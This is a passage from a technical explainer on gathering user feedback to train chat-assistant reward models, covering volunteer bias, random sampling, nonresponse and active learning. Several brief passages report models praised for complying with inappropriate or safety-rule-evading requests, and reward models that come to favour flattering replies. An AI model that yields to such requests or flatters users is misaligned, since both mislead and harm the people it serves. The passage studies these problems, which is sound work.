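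Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much more feedback in the same collection. They read 34 WildChat conversations message by message and marked 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Chance can explain only a small part of the gap. They counted any rephrased request or call for clarification as feedback, and the definition clearly has a large effect on the count. Complaints were frequent later in conversations and praise was rare. When they had GPT-4o-mini do the marking, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Using a model to detect feedback in effect adds another filter, which blunt complaints probably pass more easily than polite ones.

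Some of the praise could teach a model the wrong thing. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the praised replies came from attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. In WildChat, however, the prompts that drew praise were of higher quality than average.

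Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints improve training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite WildChat replies that users had complained about, taking the complaints into account, and trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on the results. As a control, they trained Vicuna-7B on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the complaint-trained model scored 6.86 and the control 6.19. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed tasks, the complaint-trained model scored 23.4, below both the control (28.7) and Vicuna-7B without either round of training (26.0). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

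Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that automated judges overlook the improvement. They had models revise answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model's revisions addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when the model had seen it and 70% when it hadn't. The smaller model's figures were 53% and 26%. But in cases where the larger model fixed the problem only when it had seen the complaint, an AI judge preferred the successful revision just 34% of the time.

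A result from Liu and colleagues' paper supports this. In LMSYS, a reward model preferred the complaint-based rewrite to a fresh answer in 19% of cases when it saw only the original question, and in 48% when it also saw the complaint. Without the complaint, a judge has little information about what the user wanted, so it can hardly reward a reply for providing it. The figures from real conversations are shaky, though, because the automated check tests whether a revision does what the complaint asked, which favours a model that was given the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. The evidence is better for replies that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where they knew the right answer and the agreement was high. In the cases where only the larger model's corrected version was right, the judge picked it 55% of the time.

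Many complaints express what one user wants rather than a fault in the reply, which is a problem when they are used to train a reward model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which complaints contained something that should apply to every user asking the same question, and it found that only 47.9% did. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been perfectly good. A developer who records it as a failure trains the reward model to give non-vegan pasta recipes lower scores for everyone.

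Extracting feedback from conversation text removes the need for a click, but much selection remains because users have to continue the conversation. A user who gives up after a useless first reply leaves the same record as one who got what they needed. *WildFeedback* also took its signs of satisfaction from earlier work on conversations with thumbs ratings, so people who click helped define what counts as satisfaction for everyone else.

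### What volunteers are good for

Volunteered feedback takes almost no work to collect, and users give it when they choose. It is also an efficient way to find failures. In the thumbs example, half of the 320 clicks are on conversations that went wrong, so an engineer who reads all 320 conversations finds 160 failures. Reading 320 randomly chosen conversations would turn up 64, and the engineer would have to recognise them without users' clicks as a guide.

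Volunteered feedback has a greater advantage when faults are rare. Suppose a bug spoils 100 conversations in a million. If the software asks for feedback in one conversation in 200 and a tenth of users answer, the chance of hearing from at least one affected user is about 5%. If 8% of affected users click thumbs-down unasked, the developer gets eight reports. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on false statements, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. For this purpose, the reports must be accurate, but it matters little that they are unrepresentative. However, waiting for volunteers only finds failures that users notice, and most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of noticing.

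Clicks can also show whether a new version is better, provided dissatisfied users remain four times as likely to click as satisfied ones. A rise in true satisfaction from 80% to 85% would then raise the share of clicks that come from satisfied users from 50% to 59%, which exaggerates the change but gets its direction right. But suppose the new version is merely warmer, and satisfied users now click 3% of the time instead of 2%. Their share of clicks rises to 60% although nobody is more satisfied. A developer who sees only the clicks will have trouble telling these two cases apart.

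Whether a user volunteers feedback is a poor measure of how much a reply mattered to them, because it also depends on habit, spare time and whether they have noticed the button. There is a case for giving strong feelings more weight, since a reply that ruins someone's afternoon matters more than one that mildly pleases them. But a developer who wants to do that could ask users how strongly they feel instead of relying on the volunteers' average.

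## Ask at random, and see who answers

A developer can choose whom to ask at random instead of waiting for volunteers. For each conversation, the software requests feedback with a set probability, say 0.01, regardless of the topic, the user's mood or the quality of the reply. The conversations it picks therefore resemble the whole traffic in these respects, and even in ones nobody has thought to record, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of requests grows. However, the people who answer may differ from the people who were asked.

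### Designing the draw

Assume for the moment that everyone answers. If 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations satisfied the user, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points either way. The total traffic hardly matters, since 1,000 answers reveal about as much about 100 million conversations as about 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

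The formula treats every answer as independent. But under a simple random draw, heavy users receive several requests each, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)c$, where $m$ is the number of answers per user and $c$ is the correlation between two answers from the same user. If 100 users give ten answers each and $c$ is 0.3, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.8 points.

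A *stratified* random draw divides conversations into groups by something known beforehand, such as topic, then draws at random within each group. Suppose legal questions make up 10% of traffic and 44% of the people who ask them are satisfied, compared with 84% of everyone else, so the overall figure is again 80%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 legal conversations, giving that topic a margin of 9.7 points. If the developer instead collects 500 answers from each group, the margin for legal questions falls to 4.4 points, while the overall margin, after weighting the groups back to their real shares, rises only from 2.5 to 2.9. The software has to classify the topic before it asks, but errors don't bias the overall figure, because the weights are based on the probability of asking that was actually used.

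Drawing users first and then one conversation from each is difficult because the software must decide whether to ask before it knows how many conversations the user will have. It can use last month's count as an estimate. If a selected user had 100 conversations last month, the software asks for feedback in each new one with a probability of 1 in 100, and if the user had four, the probability is 1 in 4. Both users will receive one request on average if they have as many conversations as they did last month.

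Random designs are inefficient at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the system asks for feedback in 1% of conversations, it will ask an affected user about once per million conversations. If 40% of those users answer, the developer needs 50 million conversations to collect 20 reports. Even a thousand answers without one report of the failure rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, 30 times the true rate. Stratifying helps if the failure is concentrated in a topic the developer already suspects.

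### When some people don't answer

In the earlier example, 80% of users were satisfied, but dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click a thumbs button, so the log showed 50%. Now suppose the assistant asks 1,000 randomly chosen users, and 30% of the satisfied and 40% of the dissatisfied answer. The log contains 240 positive and 80 negative answers, or 75% satisfaction. The error falls from 30 points to 5 because the dissatisfied are now only a third more likely to answer than the satisfied. (The covariance formula agrees, at −0.016/0.32 = −0.05.)

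An analyst who treats the 320 answers as a random sample will report a margin of error of 4.7 points, and the resulting range of 70.3% to 79.7% just misses the true satisfaction rate. Without any assumption about the 680 users who didn't answer, the analyst can conclude only that satisfaction is between 24%, if all of them were dissatisfied, and 92%, if all were satisfied.

Random requests improve comparisons in the same way. Of the 10,000 tenants, 6,000 preferred the short reply, but the votes favoured the long one. If random requests brought the response rates to 30% among tenants who preferred the short reply and 40% among those who preferred the long one, the short reply would win by 1,800 votes to 1,600. The learned gap would be 0.12, which is much smaller than the correct 0.41 but has the right sign.

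### What happened when a hotel group asked

These response rates are invented. To measure real ones, a developer needs data that includes the opinions of people who stayed silent. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found such data at a hotel group that emailed guests a private satisfaction survey after their stay. From 2014, the group asked a random quarter of those who completed the survey to also post a public review. The others could still post one unprompted. The survey gave Karaman the private ratings of 389,789 guests, including those who never posted a review.

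The study's estimates imply the following chances of writing a review:

| Private rating (out of 10) | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to write a review as those who gave a 7, but with one they were only 1.6 times as likely. Karaman compared reviewers' private ratings with those of all guests, using a mismatch score that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The score was 0.078 for guests who received no request and 0.016 for those who did.

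Asking guests for reviews did not make the average rating more accurate. In a simulation of a typical hotel, the true average was 4.41 out of 5. Reviewers averaged 4.50 if the hotel asked nobody and 4.52 if it asked everyone. Furious and delighted guests were both overrepresented among unprompted reviewers, and their ratings partly offset each other. Requests reduced both surpluses, so the average barely changed, and a developer who tracked only the average would have concluded that asking made no difference. The error also runs in the opposite direction from the thumbs example, because these hotels had many delighted guests who were keen to leave reviews.

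Karaman's "true" ratings come from a survey that only about 2% of invited guests completed, so they may not represent all guests. Roughly half of the guests asked to write a review did so, but they had just agreed to another request, which tends to make people agree to the next. A chat assistant that interrupts someone's work would probably get far fewer answers.

Requests may also change the feedback people volunteer elsewhere. Karaman found 48% fewer one-star reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor for 151 hotels that had taken part in an early trial. The trial lasted a week and the count covered 120 days, so the drop looks too large for the trial to have caused, though some decrease is plausible. If people who have just answered a request are less likely to press the thumbs button, a developer who introduces random requests can't safely compare the number of clicks before and after.

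### Response rates are a poor guide to bias

A survey's response rate may be a poor guide to how biased its results are. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, pooled 959 estimates from 59 studies designed to measure that bias directly. They found very little correlation between response rate and the size of the bias, according to *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), a post on a survey methods blog. Part of the reason is that bias can differ between questions in the same survey. People who answer may be typical in how they rate recipes but not in how they rate legal advice. The post also describes a re-analysis by Brick and Tourangeau, who combined the estimates into one score per survey. Their results depended somewhat on how they combined the estimates, so the strength of the link between response rate and bias is still uncertain.

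Working harder to get answers doesn't reliably reduce bias. A National Academies review, citing Groves (2006) among others, found no proof that raising the response rate automatically reduces bias, and warned that extraordinary efforts to raise it might increase bias for some estimates.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 survey about the first Covid lockdown, conducted with Norway's national statistics agency. The agency drew 10,000 adults at random and invited most of them to answer online. It also varied the reward at random, offering some people nothing and others a chance of up to 10% of winning a card worth about $110. Official records showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied.

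With no reward, 45.7% took part, and their average earnings before the lockdown were 18% above the true figure. With the highest rewards, 51.6% took part, and the error grew to 30%. The additional participants differed even more from the people who didn't take part than the original participants did. Adjusting for age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial bias and made some estimates worse. J-PAL, a research centre that had advised researchers to reduce bias by raising response rates, changed its guidance because of the study.

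### Asking the same people again

A survey usually contacts someone once, but a chat assistant can ask the same person every week. Experience-sampling studies give some idea of the effects of asking repeatedly. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) sent 26,750 short questionnaires to the phones of 592 people in Germany, up to four a day during two two-week periods. Participants answered 78.2%. That rate is inflated because the researchers had excluded people who answered less than a fifth of their questionnaires, and the phone showed a questionnaire only when its owner was using it.

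Whether someone would answer was predictable. The best predictors were measures of past behaviour, such as the share of earlier questionnaires the person had answered, followed by whether the person was at home or at work. If chat users behave similarly, repeatedly asking them at random will keep producing answers from the same willing people.

Even when it's possible to predict which questionnaires people will miss, the answers they do give aren't necessarily biased. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, 169 participants answered 65% of their questionnaires on average, and those with more symptoms of anxiety or depression answered just as many as the others. But being prone to anxiety isn't the same as being in a bad mood when a questionnaire arrives, and nobody knows what mood participants were in when they didn't answer.

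Random timing also lowers the response rate. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people received about 11.5 prompts a day and answered 63.4% of them. The odds of an answer were 21% lower for prompts sent at random times than for prompts sent after a spell of sitting or walking.

The lower response rate in this study than in the German one fits the idea that frequent requests wear people out, but the studies differed in too many other ways to settle it. Reiter and Schoedel report that some earlier research found fewer answers when questionnaires were longer or more numerous. A review and an experiment found that only payment made a difference. Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, so chat users who just want help with a landlord probably lose patience sooner.

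A simple random draw of conversations puts most of the burden of feedback requests on heavy users. At an asking rate of 5%, someone with 100 conversations a month receives an average of five requests a month, while someone with one conversation a month receives one every 20 months. A limit on requests per user spreads the burden, but the developer has to record how much the limit lowers the probability of asking in heavy users' conversations.

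### Getting more people to answer

The easiest remedy is to ask a shorter question. Rating a reply takes a second, but comparing two full-page answers means reading both, so patient users are more likely to respond and others may choose carelessly. Shorter questions provide less detail, since a thumbs-down doesn't explain what went wrong. They can also exclude people with middling opinions. Karaman argues that thumbs give these people no suitable option, and suggests that platforms keep five-point scales and ask for ratings instead.

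*Reminders* interrupt people a second time. In Norway, people who replied after a late reminder earned less than those who had replied earlier, so reminders shifted the sample in the opposite direction from payments. Dutz and colleagues' explanation is that payment can persuade people who saw the invitation and declined, while a reminder can reach people who never noticed it. A chat company can at least record whether a user dismissed a request or left before it appeared, but a user reminded two days later will have half forgotten the conversation.

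*Incentives* cost more than they seem to because the developer also pays everyone who would have answered anyway. In the Norwegian survey, each additional answer cost about $80. Whether payment improves the sample depends on whom it attracts. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues use data from Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, to argue that rewards can bring in people with moderate opinions who otherwise wouldn't write a review. In the Norwegian survey, though, incentives brought in people who were unlike the silent group. An assistant that offers free credit may also attract users who click anything to get it.

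A developer can detect nonresponse bias without official records by offering incentives at random. Suppose 10,000 users receive a plain request, and 3,200 answer, 75% of them satisfied. Another 10,000 are offered a small credit, and 4,000 answer, 78% of them satisfied. Because the offers were random, the two groups should be equally satisfied overall. The credit brought in 800 additional answers, of which 3,120 − 2,400 = 720 were positive. The people who answer only for a credit, whom the plain request missed, are therefore 90% satisfied. This reasoning fails if the credit itself improves people's mood. A reward is less likely to change answers in the Norwegian survey, which asked mostly about facts, such as whether someone had applied for unemployment benefit.

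Estimating the opinions of people who never answer is much harder. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) does so from the differences between early and late respondents, without randomised payments. But when Dutz and colleagues extrapolated from people who had responded because of payment, two standard methods estimated employment before the lockdown at 77% and 83%, while the true figure was 57%.

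A more direct approach is to pick some of the users who didn't respond at random and try much harder to reach them. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey in the United States, makes more attempts to contact people in such a subsample and assigns them its best interviewers, along with specialists in persuading reluctant people. A chat company might send a personal email and offer a larger payment.

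In the running example, 320 of 1,000 users answered, 240 of them positively, and 680 stayed silent. The developer picks one in ten of the silent users at random, or 68 people. If all 68 answer, about 56 should be satisfied. Each stands for ten people, so the estimate is (240 + 560)/1,000, or 80%, which is correct. The estimate is no longer biased, but its margin of error widens from 4.7 to about 6.3 points because 68 people represent all 680 silent users.

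The result depends on getting answers from nearly everyone in the follow-up group. If 60% of the satisfied people and 80% of the dissatisfied people answer, the estimate is about 77%. The developer also needs a way to contact people after they leave, which rules out anyone without an account. And 68 extra judgements are far too few to train a reward model to predict what silent users want.

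## Ask when the model is uncertain

A random sample of replies includes many whose ratings a reward model could already predict. If the model assigns a 99% probability that users prefer one reply, and users do nearly always prefer it, one more answer barely changes the model. *Active learning* means picking the questions whose answers should improve a model the most. The developer trains a model on a few answers, uses it to score a large pool of unanswered questions, asks users the highest-scoring ones, retrains the model and repeats. For a chat assistant, a question is usually a pair of replies to the same prompt. The software can choose which conversations to ask about, which two replies to show, or both.

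### Scoring the questions

The simplest score is how close the predicted preference is to 0.5. If the prediction is 0.73 for the tenant's two replies and 0.52 for another pair, the software asks about the other pair first.

Entropy expresses the same idea in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.84 at 0.73, 0.29 at 0.95 and 0.08 at 0.99. When users choose between two replies, ranking the pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close $p$ is to 0.5. Entropy becomes useful when users have a third option, such as "about the same".

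Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain the preference for close contests with chess: a game between a world champion and a beginner tells you little about either player. They also show what this score leaves out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison has two factors. If the replies differ only in one feature, such as length, and $x$ is the size of the difference, the information is

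$$I = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both replies are equally likely to be preferred and 0.0475 when one has a 95% chance, so for the same $x$ the first comparison gives about five times as much information. Two replies that differ only by a comma also have a $p$ near 0.5, but their $x$ is nearly zero. Ranking by entropy puts this pair at the top of the list, although the answer would teach the model almost nothing. When there are many features, D-optimal design picks a set of comparisons that together cover as many different features as possible. Shen and colleagues tested eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design did best.

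*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should narrow down the range of plausible models. This requires more than one model. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, train several small networks on top of a frozen language model and compute

$$U = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $\bar p$ is their average prediction. The score is known as BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. With two networks it works like this:

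| Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Entropy can't tell the last two rows apart, because the average prediction is 0.5 in both.

### Missing knowledge and noisy judgements

When both networks output 0.5, both predict that users are evenly split. When one outputs 0.95 and the other 0.05, they predict clear but opposite majorities, and a few answers will show which network is right. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the judgements themselves, and remains however much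 data the developer collects.

Suppose users split evenly on 100 pairs of replies that differ only in matters of taste, such as whether a recipe should open with a joke. In each of another 100 pairs, 95% of users prefer the same reply, but the model hasn't yet learned which. It predicts 50% for all 200 pairs, so a developer who ranks them by entropy sends half the requests to each group. After enough answers, the predictions for the second group reach 95% and their entropy falls to 0.29 bits, while the first group stays at 1 bit. Every later request then goes to the first group, where users' answers still split evenly. Ranking by expected information gain avoids this, because the expected gain from a pair falls towards zero once the networks agree that users split evenly on it.

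When users are almost evenly split between two replies, finding out which one most of them prefer also takes many answers and matters least. At the usual 95% confidence level, establishing that a majority prefers one reply takes about 9,600 answers if the true share is 51%, but only about 20 if it is 70%. If the developer picks the wrong reply in the 51% case, only two more users in every hundred see the reply they like less.

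Much of the disagreement in preference data is of this kind. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. If every pair were equally contentious, this would mean 72% to 85% of people side with the majority on each.

Pairs on which people disagree also make a poor test of a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Measured against one annotator picked at random, the reward model's accuracy barely changed, from 59.0% before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% after, depending on the training data. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. An entropy trigger favours pairs on which people disagree, so a developer who tests a reward model on answers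 collected this way may miss real progress.

Whether variation in feedback counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. The disagreement between heavy and light users over terse replies looks random if the inputs don't include who is asking.

### What an uncertainty trigger does to the log

Suppose 90% of an assistant's conversations are easy and 95% of their users are satisfied. The other 10% are hard, and 50% of their users are satisfied. The reward model is mostly uncertain about the hard ones, so the software asks in 20% of those and 1% of the easy ones. If everyone answers, 100,000 conversations produce this log:

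| | Conversations | Asking probability | Answers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 855 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,900 | 1,855 |

Satisfaction in the log is 64%, but the true figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. The two differ because hard conversations make up a tenth of the traffic but more than two thirds of the answers. The raw figure is therefore useless as a measure of satisfaction, though a developer who recorded the two asking probabilities can correct for them by weighting the answers.

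Satisfaction measured this way is also useless for following a trend. Suppose the reward model improves and can now predict which replies users will like in half of the hard conversations, so the software starts asking in only 1% of that half. The log now has 1,950 answers, of which 1,380 are positive, and measured satisfaction rises from 64% to 71% even though neither the assistant nor its users have changed.

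A reward model can come through this unharmed. The software computed its uncertainty from the prompt and the reply, before the user had judged anything, so this is selection on features. Within each group the log still has the right share of satisfied users, 95% and 50%. A model that can tell easy conversations from hard ones, and is flexible enough to give them different predictions, will learn both figures correctly. It will simply learn the one for hard conversations more precisely. (This no longer holds if the score also uses the user's next message, which may already contain a complaint.)

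Asking when the model is uncertain causes problems if the model can't fit the truth, which statisticians call *misspecification*. A misspecified model fits best on the kinds of conversation where the software asked most often. Suppose 70% of users in easy conversations prefer the shorter of two replies, while 70% in hard ones prefer the longer. A crude reward model can apply only one preference about length to all conversations. In a random sample, the shorter reply would win 66% of the time. In the log above it wins only 42%, because most of the answers come from hard conversations. The model therefore learns to reward long replies everywhere, which is wrong for the easy conversations that make up 90% of the traffic.

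Modern reward models are large neural networks and could easily learn two rules about length. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that model size matters in this way. Correcting for the biased sample helped simple models such as linear regression, in which every data point shifts the whole line. It did little for neural networks, in which a data point mostly affects predictions for similar cases, and sometimes made training worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) summarises their explanation. Active learning picks difficult cases, which makes the error measured on the training data too high, while overfitting makes it too low. The two effects partly cancel, so correcting only for the choice of cases leaves the measured error too low.

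That result concerns training with relatively little data, and it doesn't make the satisfaction figure of 64% reliable. A larger network also doesn't help when the input lacks the relevant fact. If hard conversations are hard because of who the user is, and the reward model receives only the text, a network of any size has to average over users, and that average depends on which users the software asked.

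### Errors the model is confident about

An uncertainty trigger finds only the gaps in a model's knowledge that show up as uncertainty in its predictions. Suppose a reward model predicts that 97% of users will prefer the more flattering of two replies, when only 40% do. The entropy of this prediction is 0.19 bits, so the pair ranks near the bottom for uncertainty and the software never asks users about it. The error goes uncorrected, and the assistant trained on the model's scores becomes more flattering.

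Volunteered feedback can easily produce such a model. Thumbs-up cluster at the end of chats, often after thanks and good wishes, and Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict thumbs therefore tend to reward flattery.

Using several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Gleave and Irving tested this by training one model on a full set of human comparisons and treating its predictions as the truth, so that they could calculate how wrong other models were on each pair. They then checked whether groups of networks disagreed more on the pairs they got wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three networks and peaked at 0.36 for 42 networks, where disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too similar, since all of them started from the same pretrained language model. If the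 networks all inherited an error from that model, they would not disagree about it.

The usual protection is to keep some chance of asking about everything. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their correction removes the bias only if every item has a non-zero chance of selection, and suggest picking at random some of the time. If flattering pairs come up in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and the software asks in at least 1% of those 5,000, the developer gets at least 50 answers. About 20 of every 50 will favour the flattering reply, where the model predicted 48 or 49, so the developer should easily notice the error.

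But asking can correct the model only when users' answers differ from its predictions. Participants in the shopping experiment rated the misleading assistant slightly higher until they learned the outcome. If people enjoy flattery when they rate a response, asking more often will only confirm the model's predictions.

### Does it beat asking at random?

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of uncertainty-based selection on language models, using human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their software repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 answers. They tried scoring comparisons by how close the model's prediction was to 50%, by the variance between several networks' predictions, and by *Thompson sampling*, which picks one of the networks at random and takes the comparison that network rates highest.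 None was significantly better than choosing comparisons at random. They think closeness to 50% failed because some pairs are much noisier than others, which made it hard to detect gaps in the model's knowledge. The variance score should have avoided this problem, but it depended on the poor uncertainty estimates just described. The main model had only 417 million parameters and the task was narrow, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

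Melo and colleagues returned to the same Reddit data with a language model of 7 billion parameters. BALD alone was again no better than random selection, which they attribute to duplicates. A developer can't retrain a large model after every answer, so the software picks a batch of questions at once, and the questions with the highest scores tend to be similar. Only about 70% of the prompts in each BALD batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. It needed 33% fewer answers than random selection to predict people's choices equally well, and 68% fewer when they tested the model on news articles instead of Reddit posts. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. A deployed assistant would have the same problem with duplicates, since thousands of people may ask about one news event on the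 same day. But Melo and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted choices, and didn't use it to train an assistant.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that a developer mainly needs to know which reply wins. Suppose the estimated score gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair of replies and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval is above zero, so the winner is clear. The second interval includes zero, so either reply could win. The paper's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. It then asks about the pair with the highest result, which here is the second.

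The saving can be large in theory. Suppose a system is learning 100 unrelated preferences, of which 99 are clear and one is ten times closer to a tie. If it always asks about the preference with the widest interval, it spreads its questions almost evenly and, ignoring constants and logarithms, needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 of them. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, it stops asking about each clear preference once that preference is settled, and needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

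The rule was tested on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, with only a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted unseen choices better than those trained on comparisons selected at random, by closeness to 50%, or by D-optimal design. Closeness to 50% did badly at first and caught up later, while D-optimal design started well and then stalled. The rule's reward models also picked better replies out of eight candidates, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

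They also tried a related method on artificial data with 60 easy and 40 hard comparisons. Closeness to 50% did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It directed most questions to the hard comparisons, which all tested nearly the same thing, and left many of the easy ones poorly estimated.

The theory assumes that some setting of the model reproduces users' preferences exactly. If none does, the software may stop asking about a pair even though it has the winner wrong. RLHF also requires more than the winner, because training uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

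The results are less encouraging when researchers go on to train an assistant. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt, selected two of the answers by various rules and asked an AI judge which was better. They then used the comparisons to train an assistant and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark score over the starting model:

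| How the software chose the pair | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for assistants and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, selecting pairs by uncertainty did about as well as random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the assistant. Selecting pairs with a large expected gap in quality did best for both. They suggest that a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two similar ones. In a live product, however, using such pairs would mean deliberately showing users a bad reply.

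*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a mixed rule, which picked the prompts on which the assistant was most uncertain and then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted gap. The assistant was trained with online *direct preference optimization*, which uses comparisons of the assistant's own latest replies and no separate reward model. Compared with random selection, the rule did not consistently increase how often AI judges preferred the trained assistant, and each round took about 20 times as long. Since both replies came from the same model, the gaps may have been too small to help as they did in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

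The rule did sometimes prevent a collapse. With one small model, Gemma-2B, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller in stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and no model above 7 billion parameters.

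The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an assistant trained in the standard way on 200,000. The standard version learned only from replies by the original, untrained assistant, while the new one was updated after every 64 comparisons. The new version also used a training formula modified to stop performance from collapsing, and an estimate of reward uncertainty to help choose which replies to compare. The tenfold reduction is the combined effect of these changes. The software asked about every prompt in turn, so the experiment doesn't show which conversations a developer should ask about. *PILAF*, by Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), also covers choosing which replies to compare, not which users to ask.

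Uncertainty alone is probably a weak reason to ask. The methods that did better also avoided duplicates, accounted for which winners were already clear, or looked for large differences in quality.

### Low scores are a poor sign of difficulty

Some developers look for hard prompts instead of uncertain predictions. A common shortcut is to pick the prompts on which a reward model gives the assistant's replies the lowest average score. Nie and colleagues found that at Meta this shortcut selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

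The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so training does not make scores for different prompts comparable. At Meta, longer conversations received systematically lower scores whether or not they were difficult, so the shortcut of treating low scores as a sign of difficulty misclassified easy ones as hard.

Meta switched to the *variance* of the scores across several replies to the same prompt. Suppose three replies to a first prompt score −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, and three replies to a second score −1, 1 and 3. The shortcut picks the first prompt, whose replies are almost equally good. The variances are 0.007 and 2.7, so the new rule picks the second, where the assistant sometimes does well and sometimes badly. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes their average but not their variance.

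Meta used this rule to choose prompts for training, but a developer who requests feedback in low-scoring conversations would get the same distortion. Selecting by variance can also favour topics whose replies differ more. Meta therefore also sets limits by category when it selects conversations from its traffic. For example, no single character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.

### Users can ignore the question

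In nearly all of these experiments, every question got an answer. The Reddit and Anthropic datasets already contained people's choices, so the software only had to reveal them. In the other tests, an AI judge or a simulated user answered, whereas real users may get tired of questions or close the window.

With real users, the saving depends on the response rate. If 10% of people answer random requests, 1,000 answers take 10,000 requests. A method that needs 33% fewer answers has to collect only 670, but if 6% of people answer its harder questions, that takes about 11,200 requests, so the developer interrupts users more often than with random requests. The saving disappears once the response rate falls to 6.7%.

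A lower response rate is plausible, because uncertain pairs often contain two similar replies that users have to read closely. People who see little difference have little reason to answer, so the votes may come mainly from those with strong feelings. This kind of uneven response reversed the result of the tenants' vote, and an uncertainty trigger sends requests to the pairs where that is most likely to happen.

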